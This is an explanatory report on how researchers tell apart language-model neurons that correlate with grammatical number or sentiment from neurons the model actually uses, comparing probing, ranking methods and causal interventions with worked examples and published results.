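# Correlation and causal intervention in the study of single neurons in language models

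## What does it mean for a neuron to correlate with a grammatical feature?

A language model is a program that computes how probable each possible next word is, given some text. Engineers train it on a large body of text, adjusting its numerical parameters until it assigns high probability to the words that come next. Although nobody supplies rules of grammar, a trained model tends to assign higher probability to "the boy greets" than to "the boy greet". Researchers have searched the internal activity of such models for the place that holds the subject's grammatical number (singular or plural). Sometimes they find a single neuron, a number inside the model that is high after plural subjects and low after singular ones.

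The text enters the model as tokens, which are words or pieces of words. The model turns each token into a vector (a list of numbers), passes the vectors through a series of layers, and produces one score, called a logit, for every token in its vocabulary. The softmax function converts the logits to probabilities by exponentiating them and dividing each result by the total. The numbers the layers compute along the way are called activations. They change with the input, whereas the parameters stay fixed after training.

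Nearly all current language models use the transformer architecture, as Millière notes in *Language Models as Models of Language* (2024). Much of the early work on single neurons used an older architecture, the LSTM, and the word "neuron" means something different in each.

### Neurons in an LSTM

An LSTM (long short-term memory network) reads a sentence one word at a time. Each layer carries two vectors from word to word: a cell state $C$, which serves as memory, and a hidden state $h$, which is the part of that memory visible to the rest of the network. At word $t$ the layer updates them like this:

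$$C_t = f_t \circ C_{t-1} + i_t \circ \tilde{C}_t, \qquad h_t = o_t \circ \tanh(C_t)$$

The symbol $\circ$ means multiplication coordinate by coordinate. The candidate $\tilde{C}_t$, with values between −1 and 1, is the new content that could enter the memory at this word. The network computes the gates $f$, $i$ and $o$, with values between 0 and 1, from the current input and the previous hidden state. The forget gate $f$ sets how much of the old memory stays, the input gate $i$ sets how much of the candidate enters, and the output gate $o$ sets how much of the memory passes into $h$.

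Suppose the word "boy" sets one cell to −0.9. If the forget gate stays near 1 and the input gate near 0 while the network reads "near the cars", the cell still holds −0.9 when the network must predict the verb. If the input gate opens at "cars", the new noun changes the value.

A neuron in an LSTM is one such cell together with its gates. *The emergence of number and syntax units in LSTM language models* (Lakretz, Kruszewski and colleagues, 2019) studies a model with two layers of 650 neurons each, or 1,300 in total. Because the output gate can close, a neuron may hold the subject's grammatical number in $C$ while its $h$ is close to zero, and a researcher who records only $h$ will miss it.

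### Neurons in a transformer

A transformer keeps a separate vector for every token position, called the residual stream, and each layer adds to it. An attention block moves information between positions. An MLP (multi-layer perceptron, also known as a feed-forward layer) then works on each position separately. Leaving out normalisation steps, the MLP's output $m$ at one position is

$$m = \sum_k h_k\, v_k + b, \qquad h_k = \phi(w_k \cdot r + b_k)$$

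where $r$ is the residual stream and $\phi$ is a nonlinear function applied to one number at a time. *Transformer Key-Value Memories Are Nearly as Interpretable as Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) writes the layer as this same kind of sum. The weights $w_k$ determine which pattern in the residual stream makes $h_k$ large, and $h_k$ determines how strongly the layer adds the fixed vector $v_k$ back. The interpretation goes back to *Transformer Feed-Forward Layers Are Key-Value Memories* (2020), which treats $w_k$ as a key, $v_k$ as a value and the activation as the coefficient that joins them. *Sparse Inter-Layer Dependencies of Transformer FFN Neurons* (2026) calls $v_k$ the neuron's output vector, which avoids a clash with the keys and values of attention.

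Researchers have used "neuron" for three different quantities: the activation $h_k$, one coordinate of the MLP output $m$, and one coordinate of the residual stream $r$. Unless stated otherwise, a transformer neuron here is $h_k$, the activation before the down-projection (the multiplication by the vectors $v_k$). We use this definition because the function $\phi$ acts on each $h_k$ individually, which encourages features to line up with single activations, while a coordinate of $m$ mixes contributions from every neuron in the layer. *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* (Arora, Wu and colleagues, 2026) compared the two on subject-verb agreement in Llama 3.1 8B and needed about a hundred times fewer units with activations than with MLP output coordinates. Many studies of BERT, a transformer that predicts a hidden word from the words on both sides, instead counted the 768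 coordinates of a layer's output vector, so their "neurons" are residual stream coordinates. The definition also affects how many neurons a model has. Pythia-1b, a small open model, has 2,048 residual stream coordinates but 131,072 MLP neurons, with 8,192 in each of its 16 layers.

### The number agreement task

To test whether a neuron matters for grammar, researchers need a behaviour to measure. The standard one, subject-verb agreement, comes from Linzen, Dupoux and Goldberg (2016), *Assessing the Ability of LSTMs to Learn Syntax-Sensitive Dependencies*. A third-person present-tense verb in English agrees in number with the head noun of its subject. In "the boy near the cars greets", the head noun is "boy". A model that matched the verb to the nearest noun, "cars", would choose "greet".

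In ordinary text, the common nouns in a sentence are usually enough to predict whether the verb is singular or plural. Linzen and colleagues drew about 1.35 million agreement problems from Wikipedia and trained an LSTM to predict the verb's number. It erred on 0.83% of them, and a version that received only the common nouns, in order, erred on 4.2%. When the last noun between the subject and the verb had the opposite number from the subject, the full network's error rate rose to 6.5% for singular subjects and 5.4% for plural ones, while the noun-only version's rose to 46.4%.

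Lakretz and colleagues built their sentences from templates, with 600 sentences for each combination of singular and plural. They tested an LSTM language model with no special training on agreement, and measured accuracy as the share of sentences on which it gave the correct verb form a higher probability than the wrong one. With a phrase such as "near the car" between subject and verb, the model scored 99.2% when both nouns were singular and 99.0% when both were plural. When the nouns differed in number, it scored 92.0% on sentences like "the boys near the car greet" and 87.2% on sentences like "the boy near the cars greets".

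Accuracy records only which form wins. The logit difference records by how much:

$$\mathrm{LD} = \mathrm{logit}(\textit{greets}) - \mathrm{logit}(\textit{greet}) = \log \frac{p(\textit{greets})}{p(\textit{greet})}$$

The two expressions are equal because softmax divides the exponentiated logits of both forms by the same total, which cancels. A difference of 0 means no preference, and a difference of 2 means "greets" is about 7.4 times as probable as "greet". Changing one neuron might lower the difference from 3 to 2 and leave every answer correct, so a study that reported only accuracy would show no effect.

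The measures can also move in opposite directions. Yao, Boguraev and colleagues (2026), in *The Emergence and Sparsification of a Syntactic Circuit*, followed pythia-1b through training. Between step 2,000 and the final step, 143,000, the model's mean difference in log probability rose from 3.21 to 3.48 while its accuracy fell from 99.0% to 94.8%. The remaining errors were on sentences whose interfering noun had the opposite number. Their accuracy measure is stricter than that of Lakretz and colleagues because it counts a minimal pair, such as "the key to the cabinet" and "the keys to the cabinet", only if the model gets both right. Early in training the models always preferred the singular verb, which would score 50% on a balanced set scored sentence by sentence but scores 0% on pairs.

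### Finding a neuron that follows number

A neuron correlates with grammatical number if its activation tends to differ between singular and plural subjects. Whether it does depends on which sentences are tested and where in them the activation is measured, since an activation that differs between "boy" and "boys" at the noun may no longer differ three words later.

The oldest method is to look at how a neuron's activation changes across a text. Karpathy, Johnson and Li (2015), in *Visualizing and Understanding Recurrent Networks*, trained LSTMs to predict the next character of *War and Peace* and of the Linux source code, then coloured the text by the value of one cell at a time. One cell started high on each line and decayed until the line break. Others switched on inside quotation marks, and one of these tracked a quotation for about 230 characters, although training passed error signals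 back over only 100. Such pictures are good at suggesting what a cell tracks, but they don't show how often the pattern fails, and the researcher has to choose which cells to show.

A single-neuron score fixes the first of those problems. The usual score is the AUC, the area under the curve that plots correct detections against false alarms as a threshold moves. If we draw one plural and one singular sentence at random, the AUC is the probability that the neuron's activation is higher on the plural one. A value of 0.5 means no separation, 1 means perfect separation, and 0 means perfect separation with the sign reversed. Lakretz and colleagues found ten neurons from which they could decode the subject's number with an AUC above 0.9 while the network processed the subject. When an interfering noun of the other number appeared, the AUC dropped to 0 because the neurons now separated the sentences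 perfectly by the number of that noun instead.

To rank thousands of neurons, researchers often train a probe, a separate classifier that predicts the feature from the activations. A linear probe computes a weighted sum of all the activations and converts it into a probability of "plural". Researchers then rank the neurons by the absolute values of their weights. *Evaluating Neuron Interpretation Methods of NLP Models* (2023) describes a common variant with an L1 penalty, which penalizes the sum of the weights' absolute values and pushes most weights to zero. In *Learning to Generate Reviews and Discovering Sentiment*, Radford, Jozefowicz and Sutskever (2017) used this method to find a unit that correlated with sentiment, rather than a grammatical feature, in an LSTM variant with 4,096 units trained on Amazon reviews. A threshold on that unit classified film reviews as positive or negative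 with 92.30% accuracy, compared with 92.88% for a classifier with access to all 4,096.

Weights are harder to interpret when several neurons carry the same information, because a weight then depends on what the other neurons already supply. Antverg and Belinkov (2021), in *On the Pitfalls of Analyzing Individual Neurons in Language Models*, proposed a ranking that needs no classifier. For a feature with two values it is the absolute difference between the neuron's two mean activations:

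$$r_k = \left|\, \bar{h}_k^{\text{plural}} - \bar{h}_k^{\text{singular}} \right|$$

Take three neurons with invented activations, recorded just before the verb:

| Neuron | boy … car | boy … cars | boys … car | boys … cars | Singular mean | Plural mean | Difference | AUC |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.2 | 0.4 | 1.8 | 2.0 | 0.3 | 1.9 | 1.6 | 1 |
| B | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.3 | 0.3 | 0.1 | 0.3 | 0.2 | 1 |
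| C | 0.0 | 3.0 | 1.0 | 4.0 | 1.5 | 2.5 | 1.0 | 0.75 |

The neurons rank A, C, B by difference in means. By AUC, A and B tie and C comes last. Neuron B separates the subjects perfectly, but on a small scale, and the difference in means does not correct for scale. Neuron C responds mostly to the second noun. Its activation rises by 3 for "cars" and by only 1 for the subject "boys". If we drop the two middle columns, where the nouns disagree in number, the differences become 1.8 for A, 0.2 for B and 4.0 for C, so C ranks first even though it mainly follows the wrong noun.

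Antverg and Belinkov compared the 100 neurons in a multilingual version of BERT that ranked highest for grammatical number in Spanish with the 100 that ranked highest in French. The lists shared 70 neurons, whereas two random lists would share about 13. This overlap is decent evidence that the ranking reflects something about number that isn't specific to the words of one language, but it doesn't show what the model does with those neurons.

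### Encoded and used

Information is *encoded* in an activation if one can read it from that activation. It is *used* if changing it there changes the model's output in the matching way. For example, moving a neuron from its singular value towards its plural value should make plural verbs more probable. All the measures above concern encoding, because they compare activations with labels that a researcher attached to the sentences and do not examine how the model uses those activations in later computation.

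Lasri, Pimentel and colleagues (2022) state in *Probing for the Usage of Grammatical Number* that a model can use a property in a representation only if the property can be extracted from it, but that extractability does not guarantee use. Later layers cannot recover information that the vector does not contain, and they may not use everything a probe can read from it. Antverg and Belinkov call a neuron used for a feature only if modifying the neuron also changes the model's prediction with respect to that feature and no other.

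Testing for use takes an intervention: a researcher sets an activation by hand and reruns the rest of the model. On "the boy near the cars", neuron A has the value 0.4. The researcher replaces it with 1.9, its plural mean, leaves the input and everything computed earlier as it was, and recomputes everything that depends on the neuron. In an LSTM that includes the words still to come. Writing the replacement as $\mathrm{do}(h_k = c)$, the effect is

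$$\Delta_k = \mathrm{LD}(x;\ \mathrm{do}(h_k = c)) - \mathrm{LD}(x)$$

If the logit difference falls from 3.0 to 1.0, the verb prediction depended on that neuron's value. If it stays at 3.0, the change made no difference for this sentence, however well A separates singular from plural. The replacement $c$ may also be zero, the neuron's overall mean or its value on another input, and the result can depend on the choice. Radford and colleagues tried a version of this in 2017, when they held their sentiment unit at 1 or −1 while the model generated reviews. The reviews were positive or negative to match, although some negative ones contained positive sentences.

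Researchers only gradually came to demand interventions as a matter of routine. Karpathy and colleagues published their coloured texts in 2015, the year of the first probing studies that Belinkov lists in *Probing Classifiers* (2021), and for some years probes were the main tool for questions about grammar. Belinkov objected that researchers train a probe after the model and separately from it, so the probe's accuracy cannot show whether the model relies on what the probe finds. Interventions on agreement began in 2018, when Giulianelli and colleagues used a probe's gradients to adjust the states of an LSTM and, by Belinkov's account, improved its performance on agreement examples. In 2019 Lakretz and colleagues set each unit of their LSTM to zero in turn and found two on which long-distance agreement depended. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) still warns that later layers may never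 use a property that a probe decodes, and *Decodability is Not Causality* (2026) reports that many features with weight in a probe have little influence on behaviour. Yao and colleagues rank neurons by a gradient method, use the ranking to form hypotheses, and intervene before they call a neuron part of the mechanism. In pythia-1b, their interventions identified 18 neurons and one attention head as the main channel for agreement.

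## Why can a neuron track a feature that the model does not use it for?

Words and earlier activations set a neuron's value, which may in turn affect later activations and logits. A correlation between that value and the subject's grammatical number is evidence about what causes the value, but it doesn't show whether the neuron affects the verb. A causal diagram separates causes from effects by drawing an arrow from one quantity to another if changing the first, while holding everything else fixed, can change the second.

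### A shared cause

The subject's grammatical number can drive two neurons, A and B, when only A affects the verb scores. Both neurons then separate singular from plural, but the model doesn't use B to choose the verb.

We can work this through with the invented neurons A and B from the earlier table, which both had an AUC of 1. Suppose the logit difference depends on them like this:

$$\mathrm{LD} = 2.75 - 2.5\,h_A + 0\,h_B$$

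A positive value favours "greets" and a negative one favours "greet". We then ablate each neuron in turn by fixing it at its mean over the four sentences, 1.1 for A and 0.2 for B.

| Sentence | A | B | LD | LD, A ablated | LD, B ablated |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| boy … car | 0.2 | 0.1 | 2.25 | 0 | 2.25 |
| boy … cars | 0.4 | 0.1 | 1.75 | 0 | 1.75 |
| boys … car | 1.8 | 0.3 | −1.75 | 0 | −1.75 |
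| boys … cars | 2.0 | 0.3 | −2.25 | 0 | −2.25 |

The model has no preference on any sentence when A is removed, but removing B changes nothing. B still predicts the subject's number perfectly. It also predicts the model's choice of verb perfectly, because A and B rise and fall together. Multiplying B's activations by ten would not give it any effect, because its weight is zero. Its singular and plural means would then differ by 2.0, compared with 1.6 for A, so a ranking by difference in means would put B first.

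An appendix to *Causal Abstractions of Neural Networks* (2021) gives an even smaller example, a network that adds three numbers $i$, $j$ and $k$. Its three hidden units compute $i+j$, $i+j+k$ and $k$, and their output weights are 0, 1 and 0. For the input 3, 4, 5, the units hold 7, 12 and 5, and the output is 12. A researcher who probed the units would find $i+j$ in one and $k$ in another, and might conclude that the network adds the first two numbers and then the third. But we could set both of those units to any value and the output would still be 12.

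In a transformer the equivalent of a zero weight is a matter of geometry. Leaving out the final normalisation, a neuron's direct contribution to the logit difference is

$$h_k \; v_k \cdot (u_{\text{greets}} - u_{\text{greet}})$$

where $v_k$ is the neuron's output vector and each $u$ is the vector that turns the final residual stream into the logit for that word. If $v_k$ is perpendicular to the difference between the two $u$ vectors, the contribution is zero however large $h_k$ becomes. The neuron could still affect the verb through later layers, which is why a researcher has to intervene and rerun the model rather than just inspect the weights.

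A trained model may well contain neurons like B. A neuron that does nothing for "greet" may help the model choose "their" over "his" a few words later, since number is useful for more than verbs. A model's activations can also retain number from the input without the model using it. Ravichander, Belinkov and Hovy (2020), in *Probing the Probing Paradigm*, tested this with models that judge whether one sentence follows from another. They trained some of the models only on sentence pairs in which every subject was singular, about 102,000 in all, so that number could not help with the task. They then trained probes to read the subject's number from the models' sentence vectors, where guessing would be right 50% of the time. For a model that averages the hidden states of an LSTM run in both directions, the probe was right 78.8% of the time, compared with 79.5% for a model trained on an equally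 large sample of ordinary pairs.

Much of this information came from the word vectors, which other researchers had already trained on a different task. In a further comparison, a probe reached 76.5% accuracy on a model with those vectors and 67.7% on the same type of model with vectors that started from random values. Ravichander and colleagues inferred from the way they built the training data that the models did not need number, and did not intervene on the models to check.

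*Dissociating Decodability and Causal Use in Bracket-Sequence Transformers* (2026) intervened on transformers trained on sequences of brackets, a task for which the correct mechanism is known. To close a bracket correctly, a model needs the type of the most recent bracket that is still open. Probes could read that type from the model, along with the nesting depth and a measure of distance in the tree that the brackets form. Removing the directions the probes had found for depth and distance barely affected performance, but blocking the model's attention to the most recent open bracket made performance collapse. The two interventions differ in kind, so the sizes of their effects aren't strictly comparable, but a near-zero effect for depth and distance is what we would expect if the model encodes that information without using it.

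### Features that coincide

A neuron may also track something else that usually agrees with the subject's number, such as the number of the last noun before the verb. Call such a neuron L. In the diagram, an arrow runs to L from the last noun but not from the subject. When the subject is the last noun, as in "the boy greets", we cannot tell by measuring L which of the two it tracks.

Suppose the subject is the last noun in 900 of 1,000 test sentences, and the last noun has the same number as the subject in half of the other 100. L then gives the subject's number correctly in 950 sentences, or 95%. It is wrong in the remaining 50, where the last noun and the subject differ in number. A neuron that followed the subject would be right in those too, so only these 50 sentences distinguish it from L. Averaging over the whole set makes L's errors in them easy to miss.

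Ordinary English text is a poor test for this reason. *Syntactic Structure from Deep Learning* (2020), a review, notes that the subject's head noun is the most recent noun before the verb in the overwhelming majority of English sentences. In the Wikipedia data of Linzen and colleagues, 68% of subjects were singular, so a classifier that always answered "singular" would be right about two times in three. Sentences with several interfering nouns of the opposite number better distinguish a model that follows nouns from one that follows structure. With four such nouns, the error rate was 17.6% for the full network and as high as 84% for the noun-only version.

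Sentences like "the boy near the cars greets" show that L does not track the subject, but they would not show this for a neuron that follows the *first* noun. Lakretz and colleagues cite earlier suggestions that LSTMs may rely partly on such a rule. Linzen and colleagues constructed a pair of sentence openings that can reveal both kinds of neuron and differ by only one function word. After "the toy of the boys", the next verb should be singular, to agree with "toy". After "the toy that the boys", it should be plural, to agree with "boys". A neuron that follows the last noun has its plural value in both openings, and one that follows the first noun has its singular value in both. Only a neuron that follows the subject of the coming verb changes its value between them.

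L differs from B in that the model may well use it to choose the verb. The last-noun neurons in the LSTM of Lakretz and colleagues, for example, help with agreement over short distances. If L affects the verb scores, it pushes them toward the correct verb in 950 of our sentences and toward the wrong one in 50. Ablating L could then lower overall accuracy but raise accuracy on the sentences with a misleading noun. A drop in overall accuracy would show that L matters for the verb, but it would not justify calling L a subject-number neuron. Justifying that label requires measuring the effect separately for each type of sentence.

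### Neurons that matter without correlating

The reverse also happens when a neuron affects the verb scores but the subject's number doesn't affect the neuron. Suppose the constant 2.75 in the equation for A and B comes from a neuron K, which has an activation of 1 on every sentence and a weight of 2.75. Its AUC for number is 0.5, because its activation never varies. If we set K to zero, the four logit differences become −0.5, −1.0, −4.5 and −5.0, and the model chooses "greet" every time. Accuracy on singular subjects falls from 100% to 0%, while accuracy on plural subjects stays at 100%. On that evidence alone, K would seem to encode the singular. If we instead set K to its mean, nothing changes, because K's activation is already 1 on every sentence.

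Large models contain real cases. Sun, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *Massive Activations in Large Language Models*, found a handful of enormous activations in the residual stream of models such as LLaMA2-7B. (These are residual stream coordinates at particular tokens, so they are not neurons in the sense used here.) On short sentences, at most four of about 40,000 activations in a layer's output qualified. Over 100 texts, the largest averaged 2,556.8 with a standard deviation of 141.0, while an activation of median size averaged 0.2. Sun and colleagues replaced these activations at the layer where they first appear and measured average accuracy on five question sets:

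| Activations in LLaMA2-7B | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| Unchanged | 68.95% |
| Set to zero | 36.75% |
| Set to their means | 68.94% |

Setting the same number of median-sized activations to zero did no harm. The model depends on the large activations staying large, yet they carry almost no information about the particular text. A search for neurons that correlate with number or any other feature of the input would miss them.

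A neuron can also matter by controlling another one. The LSTM cell that stores −0.9 at "boy" keeps this value past "cars" only while its forget gate stays near 1 and its input gate near 0. Suppose that a second neuron, G, holds the gates there from the subject to the verb, whatever the subject's number, and that "cars" offers the cell a candidate value of +0.9. If we switch G off and the gates swap values, to 0 and 1, the cell computes

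$$C = 0 \times (-0.9) + 1 \times 0.9 = 0.9$$

and the model now has a plural subject in memory. G never differed between singular and plural sentences, but the model needed it to get the verb right. Its effect also depends on the sentence. In "the boy near the car" the second noun would write −0.9 over −0.9, so ablating G changes nothing, and a test set without interfering nouns would miss G entirely. Lakretz and colleagues identified a likely neuron of this type in their LSTM, mainly from its activity and its connections to the gates of the neurons that store number.

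### What a probe adds

So far we have assumed that we could read the feature directly from one neuron. A probe's accuracy is harder to interpret because the probe is itself a trained model, and its accuracy depends partly on what it has learned. Suppose we train a probe to classify nouns as singular or plural from their activation vectors. If the vectors identify each word, the probe can memorize that "boy" is singular, "cars" is plural, and so on. It would score well even if the vectors had no separate component for number.

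Hewitt and Liang (2019), in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, proposed a way to measure this. They worked with part-of-speech tagging, in which a probe assigns each word one of 45 tags, such as singular noun or plural noun. For the control task, they drew a random tag for each word in the vocabulary and gave the word that tag wherever it appeared. Since the tags have no linguistic pattern, the only way to predict them is to identify the word and memorise its tag. They then defined

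$$\text{selectivity} = \text{accuracy on the real task} - \text{accuracy on the control task}$$

A probe with high accuracy and low selectivity could have achieved much of its score by memorising. They tested probes on the first layer of ELMo, an LSTM-based model that produces a vector for each word:

| Probe | Real tags | Random tags | Selectivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | 97.2% | 71.2% | 26.0 |
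| MLP with 1,000 hidden units | 97.3% | 92.8% | 4.5 |
| MLP with 10 hidden units | 97.2% | 80.6% | 16.6 |

The large MLP is 0.1 points more accurate than the linear probe on the real tags and more than 21 points more accurate on the random ones. Selectivity can also change how layers compare. The linear probe was slightly more accurate on ELMo's first layer than on its second (97.2% against 96.6%), but its selectivity was lower (26.0 against 31.4). Hewitt and Liang suggest that the probe may be more accurate on the first layer simply because the word is easier to identify there.

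*Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure* (2020) objected that a control task gives each word a single tag, whereas "love" is sometimes a noun and sometimes a verb, so the control rewards memorisation in a way that real language does not. *Probing via Prompting* (2022) questioned the assumption that accuracy on random tags reflects only the probe. Its method reached 74.48% on a control task, which would have made it the least selective of the probes compared, although a separate test had suggested the opposite. These objections make selectivity hard to treat as an absolute score, but it remains useful for comparing two probes on the same activations, as in the table above.

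Researchers still use control tasks and adapt them to the shortcuts a probe could take. In *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026), probes predict which hidden states from a chain of reasoning will work when copied into another run. States from earlier positions work more often, so a probe could do well just by detecting the position. One control therefore shuffles the labels among states at the same position. All 50 probes in the main analysis beat this control, with an average AUC margin of 0.284 for LLaMA 3.1 8B and 0.263 for Qwen 2.5 7B.

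A probe trained on thousands of neurons can memorise a vocabulary, which a threshold on one neuron's activation has too little capacity to do. If a researcher then ranks the neurons by their weight in the probe, a neuron may rank highly because it helps to identify particular words. The *Understanding AI from the Inside* review adds a variant of the last-noun problem. Word frequency correlates with part of speech, so a probe trained to detect one may be detecting the other.

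Even a perfectly selective probe shows only that the activations encode information. *When Does Syntax Mediate Neural Language Model Performance?* (2022) describes an activation vector that holds two copies of the same syntactic information. The probe learns to read one copy, while the later layers depend on the other. A researcher who alters the copy that the probe found will see no change in the output and may wrongly conclude that the model does not use syntax. *Amnesic Probing* (2020) proposed removing a property from the activations and measuring how the model's predictions change, which at least tests the model's behavior instead of the probe's.

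### The sentiment neuron

The best-known single neuron in a language model shows how easily these questions are confused. In 2017, Radford and colleagues found that one unit classified the sentiment of film reviews almost as well as all 4,096 units combined, and they concluded that it held almost all the sentiment information the model retained. A later version of the paper reported on a second model, trained with the same settings except for the form of its weights. Its best unit was about as accurate on the same reviews, at 92.42%, so such a unit was not an accident of one training run.

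The classification result is evidence that the unit encodes sentiment. The evidence that the model uses the unit comes from a second test, which held the unit at 1 or −1 while the model wrote reviews. OpenAI's *unsupervised sentiment neuron*, the post that announced the work, called this a direct dial for the sentiment of the text. Because the test intervenes on the language model itself and the text changed in the matching direction, it is real evidence that the model's output depends on the unit. But the evidence is thin, because the paper prints only a few random samples for each setting and doesn't measure how often the sentiment matched. Some of the negative reviews contain stray positive sentences, which the paper suggests may reflect training data with over five times as many five-star reviews as one-star ones. Forcing a unit to an extreme value also shows only that it *can* steer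 the text, not how much the model relies on it in normal operation.

Donnelly and Roegiest (2019), in *On Interpretability and Feature Representations*, re-examined the claim that the sentiment neuron held nearly all the information. They ran the language model over four sets of reviews and trained a logistic regression classifier on its final cell state. They then trained one classifier on the cell state without the sentiment neuron and another on the sentiment neuron alone.

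| Features | SST | MR | CR | IMDB |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All 4,096 neurons | 91.76% | 87.52% | 91.38% | 92.28% |
| Sentiment neuron deleted | 91.87% | 86.96% | 90.72% | 91.77% |
| Sentiment neuron only | 88.52% | 84.52% | 88.33% | 91.46% |

SST (the Stanford Sentiment Treebank) and MR contain sentences from film reviews, CR contains customer reviews, and IMDB contains full-length film reviews. On SST the classifier did slightly better without the neuron, but the difference, about one sentence in 900, is too small to show that the neuron did harm. On the other three datasets the classifier did slightly worse without it. Donnelly and Roegiest also drew 1,000 random sets of 100 neurons and trained an SST classifier on each. Most of these classifiers beat the sentiment neuron, whose score fell in the lower tail of the distribution.

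This is strong evidence against the claim that one neuron held almost all the sentiment information. It is much weaker evidence about whether the language model uses that neuron, because Donnelly and Roegiest dropped it from an external classifier's features only after the language model had run. During the run, the neuron's value could still influence the other 4,095 neurons at every step. In the causal diagram, they cut only the arrow from the neuron to the classifier. They called this ablation, but in this report ablation means replacing an activation during the model's own computation.

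In the sentiment experiments, they also trained a new classifier after each deletion, so it could learn to get the same information from other neurons. Retraining showed that the information was redundant. If they had kept the original classifier and replaced the neuron's value with its mean, they would have measured how much that classifier relied on the neuron. *Emergent Semantic Role Understanding in Language Models* (2026) draws a similar distinction for experiments on semantic roles, such as who performed an action. Ablating neurons and then retraining tests whether the model needs them to *learn* a role, while ablating them without retraining tests whether it needs them to *use* information it already has.

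Another of their experiments showed a problem similar to that of the last noun. They added the word "Wonderful" to the end of every SST test sentence, and the accuracy of the classifier trained on all the final-state features fell from 91.76% to 52.17%. With features averaged over the whole sentence, accuracy was still 89.13%. The final state evidently depended heavily on the last words read, which usually have the same sentiment as the rest of the review. The experiment used all the neurons together, so we can't tell from it how much of the failure was due to the sentiment neuron.

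One way to test whether the language model needs the sentiment neuron is to hold the neuron at its mean while the model reads ordinary reviews, then measure how much its predictions worsen. Neither paper did this, and a null result would still be ambiguous. *Explicit Fuzzy Logic in the Feed-Forward Layer* (2026) ran this type of test in a different architecture, on a unit that distinguishes function words from content words. Ablating the unit's readout changed next-token predictions by less than 0.001 nats, a negligible amount. The paper attributes this to redundancy, since training had spread the feature over many units and the model did not need any single one.

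## Do the neurons that correlate best turn out to be the ones that matter?

To study how often correlation and causal effect diverge in trained networks, researchers have ranked the same neurons twice, once by how closely their activations follow the feature and once by how much the output changes after an intervention. They often compare the two rankings using Spearman's rank correlation, which is 1 for identical rankings, 0 for unrelated ones and −1 for opposite ones.

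Morcos, Barrett and colleagues (2018), in *On the importance of single directions for generalization*, made an early comparison in networks that classify images. They gave each unit a class selectivity score (unrelated to the selectivity of a probe):

$$\text{class selectivity} = \frac{\mu_{\max} - \mu_{\text{rest}}}{\mu_{\max} + \mu_{\text{rest}}}$$

Here $\mu_{\max}$ is the unit's mean activation on the class where it is highest, and $\mu_{\text{rest}}$ is its mean activation on the other classes. Morcos and colleagues then set each unit to zero and measured how much the network's loss on test images rose. In a small network that recognises handwritten digits, the rank correlation between selectivity and this rise in loss was 0.095. In a convolutional network trained on CIFAR-10, a set of small colour images, it was −0.428, so the more selective units tended to matter less. Most of that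 negative relationship came from the early layers, and the later layers showed none. The results were similar when they replaced selectivity with mutual information, which also captures small amounts of information about many classes.

Part of this result may come from redundancy. *Selectivity considered harmful* (2020) notes that a later study confirmed the result when it ablated units one at a time, but found signs that selectivity helps when it ablated many units together. *Towards falsifiable interpretability research* (2020) describes an experiment that avoids this problem by penalising selectivity during training. The networks did not need selective units, and in some cases learning them made performance worse. But a network that has already learned selective units may still use them. Morcos and colleagues also warned that they had studied only image classes, so their result might not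 extend to other features.

### Three rankings for grammar

Antverg and Belinkov made the comparison for grammar. Their neurons are the 768 residual stream coordinates of multilingual BERT. Their data covered nine languages, 13 attributes such as number, gender and tense, and layers 2, 7 and 12, for a total of 156 combinations. For each combination they ranked the neurons in three ways:

- The linear ranking uses the neurons' weights in a linear probe.
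- The Gaussian ranking fits a multivariate normal distribution to the activations for each value of the attribute, and classifies a word by which distribution fits it best. It adds one neuron at a time, always the one that most improves the probe given the neurons it already has.
- The difference-in-means ranking is the probe-free method applied earlier to neurons A, B and C.

The first pitfall Antverg and Belinkov describe concerns how researchers had judged neuron rankings. The usual method was to train a probe on the top-ranked neurons and report its accuracy, often using the same kind of probe that had produced the ranking. High accuracy could then come from well-chosen neurons or from an effective probe. To separate these explanations, Antverg and Belinkov paired every ranking with both probes, and also tested each ranking in reverse, along with a random order.

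In almost half of the combinations, every ranking beat the random order and the random order beat every reversed ranking, as hoped. In the others, one probe did better with random or reversed neurons than the other probe did with its own best neurons. The Gaussian probe sometimes won this way. A control task showed that it was better at memorising individual words, which helped most with parts of speech. In other cases it failed because few of the useful neurons had bell-shaped distributions, and its accuracy could fall below always guessing the most common label.

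Holding the probe fixed gives a fairer comparison of the rankings. With small sets of neurons, the Gaussian ranking did best. Even the linear probe was more accurate with the top neurons from the Gaussian ranking than with the top neurons from the linear one. With larger sets, the linear ranking did better than the Gaussian. Ranking by difference in means usually did worse than both.

### Testing the rankings by intervention

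The second pitfall is that all of these accuracies measure only what the neurons encode. To find out which ranking selects neurons that the model uses, Antverg and Belinkov changed the neurons' activations and examined the words the model predicted. They did this in English, Spanish and French, where software could analyse the grammar of the predicted words. BERT received sentences with no words hidden, so without an intervention it only had to reproduce each word.

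To change an attribute from value $z$ to value $z'$, for example from singular to plural, they shifted each selected neuron along the difference between its two means:

$$h_k \leftarrow h_k + \alpha_k \left( q_k(z') - q_k(z) \right)$$

Here $q_k(z)$ is the neuron's mean activation on words with value $z$. The coefficient $\alpha_k$ was 8 for the top-ranked neuron and fell to 0 for the lowest-ranked. A neuron with a singular mean of 0.3 and a plural mean of 1.9 could therefore move by up to 12.8, far past the plural mean.

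An intervention this large can break the model, so a wrong word is weak evidence that the neurons encode grammatical number. Antverg and Belinkov therefore measured the share of all predictions that had the "correct lemma, wrong value", where a lemma is a word's dictionary form. If a shift in tense turns "makes" into "made", the error counts because the lemma is still "make", but "prepared" would not count because its lemma is different.

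For grammatical number at layer 12, the scores were as follows, with the number of shifted neurons at which each score levelled off in brackets:

| Language | Linear | Gaussian | Difference in means |
|---|---|---|---|
| English | 11% (130) | 4% (60) | 17% (110) |
| Spanish | 23% (150) | 16% (140) | 40% (80) |
| French | 7% (110) | 11% (150) | 33% (120) |

Of the 24 combinations of language, attribute and layer in this experiment, the difference in means scored highest in 19 and the linear ranking in 5. The Gaussian ranking, which had scored best on small sets under probing, never came first.

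Antverg and Belinkov suggest that the Gaussian method's success under probing came largely from its probe's ability to memorise. That can't be the whole explanation, because the linear probe also did better with small sets of neurons from the Gaussian ranking. Greedy selection may be another reason. Once the Gaussian method has chosen one neuron, a second neuron with the same information improves the probe very little, so it ranks low. The probe needs only one copy, but the model may use all of them, so shifting one leaves the others at their original values and the word may not change.

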